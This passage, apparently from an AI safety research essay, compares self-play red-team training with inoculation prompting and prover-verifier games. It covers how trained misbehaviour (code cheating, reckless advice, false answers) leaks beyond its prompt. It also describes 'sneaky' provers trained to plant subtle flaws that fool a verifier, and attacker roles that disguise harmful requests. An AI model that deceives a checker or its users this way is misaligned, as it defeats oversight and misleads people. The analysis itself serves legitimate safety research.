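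A similar measurement may reveal leakage that doesn't need a cue. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares models trained on reckless advice in different ways. It measures how far each model's internal state at the start of an answer has shifted towards recklessness when there is no system prompt. Larger shifts were associated with more reckless answers in every combination of model and task, with rank correlations from 0.49 to 0.94. Researchers could take the same measurement on a self-play model before and after training, using ordinary chat prompts, to look for effects too small to show up in a few hundred test answers.

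Self-play should make conditional misbehaviour less likely because the model learns from text it wrote itself, under the same prompt, and because it reasons before writing. Dubiński and colleagues tested each feature on models that learned to give false answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own responses and 21.6% after training on another model's. After training on its own responses, it gave no misaligned answers under prompts that were only similar to the inoculation prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell from 18.4% to 3.1% after training on another model's answers with their reasoning included, and to 6.3% when the reasoning was removed from the same data. Neither feature works in every case; for example, training on its own responses did not help Qwen3-32B.

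### How close the attacker's prompt is to the default

Some prompts contain a behaviour much better than others do. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained 120 models to find out why. They taught Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B four behaviours, including cheating on code and mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts. For each model they calculated:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

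A high value means the behaviour stayed with its prompt. Before training, they had also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal state from its state with no system prompt. The further a prompt moved it, the narrower the learned behaviour was, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread to nearly every other prompt.

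They suggest that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt close to the default changes this shared character, while training under an unusual prompt changes something more local. To test this, they first trained a model to respond under a playful prompt as it would by default. When they then taught it to cheat under that prompt, narrowness was about 0, compared with 18.5 percentage points without the first step.

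This suggests that Self-RedTeam's attacker prompt may not be very good at confining what the model learns to that role. The prompt introduces the model as an assistant that helps developers, which may be close to its default character. Llama 3.1 8B is one of Self-RedTeam's starting models, so researchers could measure the prompt's distance from the default character without training anything. If the distance is small, a role prompt further from the default might confine attack practice better.

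Zhao and colleagues also tested protecting the default character by penalising changes in how the model responds under a reference prompt. In reinforcement learning, this reduced cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, without losing the gains in accuracy. Self-RedTeam has a similar penalty, but it applies only to what the model writes as attacker and defender, so it doesn't directly protect the model's behaviour in an ordinary chat. Self-RedTeam's optional fine-tuning on the starting model's own replies gives some protection there, but only on harmless requests.

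### Where the comparison with the attacker breaks down

The attacker's role prompt resembles an inoculation prompt because it asks for the behaviour that training rewards and gives a reason for it. Inoculation weakens the pressure to change the model's general behaviour, but it does not teach the model what to do when the instruction is missing. Joint training does, through the defender's rewards. So if a self-play model refuses reliably as defender, we can't tell whether the attacker's prompt kept the effects of attack training from spreading beyond the attacker role or the defender's rewards corrected for the spread.

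The model also practises different behaviour in the two cases. In the insecure-code data, the assistant harms the user it is talking to. In red-teaming, the attacker does what the developer asked and attacks a copy of itself in a training game. This is closer to the control with a legitimate purpose, where the behaviour spread far less. But some of the attacker's skills, such as making a dangerous request look innocent, are deceptive whoever asks for them.

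One experiment could separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the defender's rewards. Researchers would train the same model only as an attacker, once with the usual role prompt and once with a prompt that asks for the same rewriting but gives no purpose. If the model trained without a stated purpose became less safe in ordinary chat than the other, that would suggest the purpose is protective. They could then add the defender's role to both versions and see how much of the difference remained. The tests could follow *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), which measures leakage across six families of prompts, none of which asks for the unwanted trait, because a single neutral prompt would probably miss effects that appear only under certain conditions.

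### Helpful and sneaky provers

In an older experiment at OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one model in two opposed roles on the same task. Their paper, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, aimed to produce solutions to school mathematics problems that people could check easily. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to follow, so they added a smaller model, the verifier, which scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The main model, the prover, tries to convince the verifier with correct solutions when it plays the helpful role and with wrong ones when it plays the sneaky role.

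Both roles use the same weights, and each training example assigns a role at random. The system prompts are identical except for an extra passage in the sneaky version, which asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, presents this as a study aid for the user, and tells the model not to point the flaw out. The sneaky prover therefore also has a legitimate purpose, though a rather weak one.

Training runs in rounds. The verifier first learns from correct and incorrect solutions that earlier provers wrote, and then the prover trains against it. To calculate the prover's reward, the algorithm takes the verifier's score for a solution and subtracts the average score of the solutions written for the same problem in the same role. If the result, *s*, is above zero, the solution was more convincing than average, and the reward depends on whether its correctness fits the role:

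| Role | Correct, *s* above 0 | Incorrect, *s* above 0 | Any solution, *s* at or below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +*s* | −*s* | −1 |
| Sneaky | −*s* | +*s* | −1 |

The two roles have opposite rewards for correctness, but both lose when a solution is unconvincing. In the toy model, the pressure to convince goes into the general tendency, and the pressure on correctness goes into the part that depends on the role. Oddly, the last column also means that a helpful prover loses 0.5 for a convincing wrong solution with *s* at 0.5, but 1 for an unconvincing correct one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule because training worked better with it than with an alternative that put correctness first.

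The role instruction changed what the model did, even though both roles used the same weights. The helpful prover could solve most problems and mostly became more accurate during each round, while the sneaky prover's accuracy eventually fell below 10%.

There was also a sign that the roles mixed, as the helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that this was "potentially due to weight sharing with the sneaky prover", but they did not test the idea by training a helpful prover alone against the same verifier. Another possible explanation is the odd rule in the reward, which can favour a convincing mistake over an unconvincing correct answer. In a separate experiment, Kirchner and colleagues gave a prover no role and rewarded it only for convincing the verifier, and its accuracy eventually collapsed even without a sneaky role.

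Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier. This could have meant that the verifier was improving, or that the weights the sneaky prover shared with the helpful one were holding it back. To tell which, the researchers trained sneaky provers with separate weights. These also needed more steps against later verifiers, so the verifier had improved, although the result doesn't rule out some interference from sharing weights.

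Kirchner and colleagues also trained a very small classifier to tell the two provers' solutions apart. It learned to do so almost perfectly in the first round, but by the last round it did no better than guessing. This probably isn't evidence that the roles mixed, because the sneaky prover is rewarded for looking like the helpful one, so successful training would make their solutions similar. If the roles had mixed, the helpful solutions would contain more errors, or the sneaky solutions more correct answers.

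The prover also restarts from its original weights each round, and only the verifier's training data carries over, so any interference between the roles has only one round to build up. A system that kept training the same prover across rounds, as Self-RedTeam keeps training the same model across steps, could show more interference.

Later work has moved away from asking one model to be both correct and easy to check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged and trains a separate translator to rewrite its solution in a form that is easy to verify. The system's accuracy did not fall. But we can't tell from this result whether the helpful prover's errors came from the pressure to be easy to check or from the influence of a sneaky role, because a fixed solver can't lose accuracy through training in either case.

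### Why red-teaming is weaker evidence for provers

The attacker and defender read different inputs and write different things, so a model can identify its role from the role prompt, the text that follows it and the kind of output required. The helpful and sneaky provers get the same kinds of problem and must both produce a worked solution, so the model can identify its role only from the role instruction.

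Suppose the two roles' inputs in the toy model differ in three ways instead of one, and training adjusts a separate number for each, just as it adjusted *b*. After the same ten steps, each number is 2. They add up to 6 for the attacker and −6 for the defender, so the model complies with harmful requests more than 99% of the time as the attacker and less than 1% as the defender, compared with 88% and 12% when there was one difference. Now suppose a user copies only the attacker's role prompt into an otherwise ordinary conversation. With three differences, the total is 2 − 2 − 2, or −2, and the model complies 12% of the time. With one difference, it complies 88% of the time.

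The attacker and defender roles should therefore be easier to separate than the two provers' roles, and harder to bring out by accident. Even if a self-play model attacks and defends well, it doesn't follow that a prover can be reliably honest under one instruction and reliably dishonest under another. The reverse inference is somewhat safer. If provers with identical problems kept their roles apart, attackers and defenders probably could too, although their rewards and subject matter differ.

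In the toy model, training relies equally on all three differences, which may not be true of a real model. In the fish-recipe experiment, GPT-4o could have relied on the request for a recipe as well as the mention of fish, but a question about a fishing trip was enough to make it misbehave. The inputs in red-teaming also overlap more than this comparison suggests, because half of the seeds in Self-RedTeam go straight to the defender. The model therefore sees the same kinds of plain harmful request in both roles, and has to rewrite them skilfully as the attacker and refuse them as the defender. For those requests, most of the difference between the two inputs is in the role prompt.
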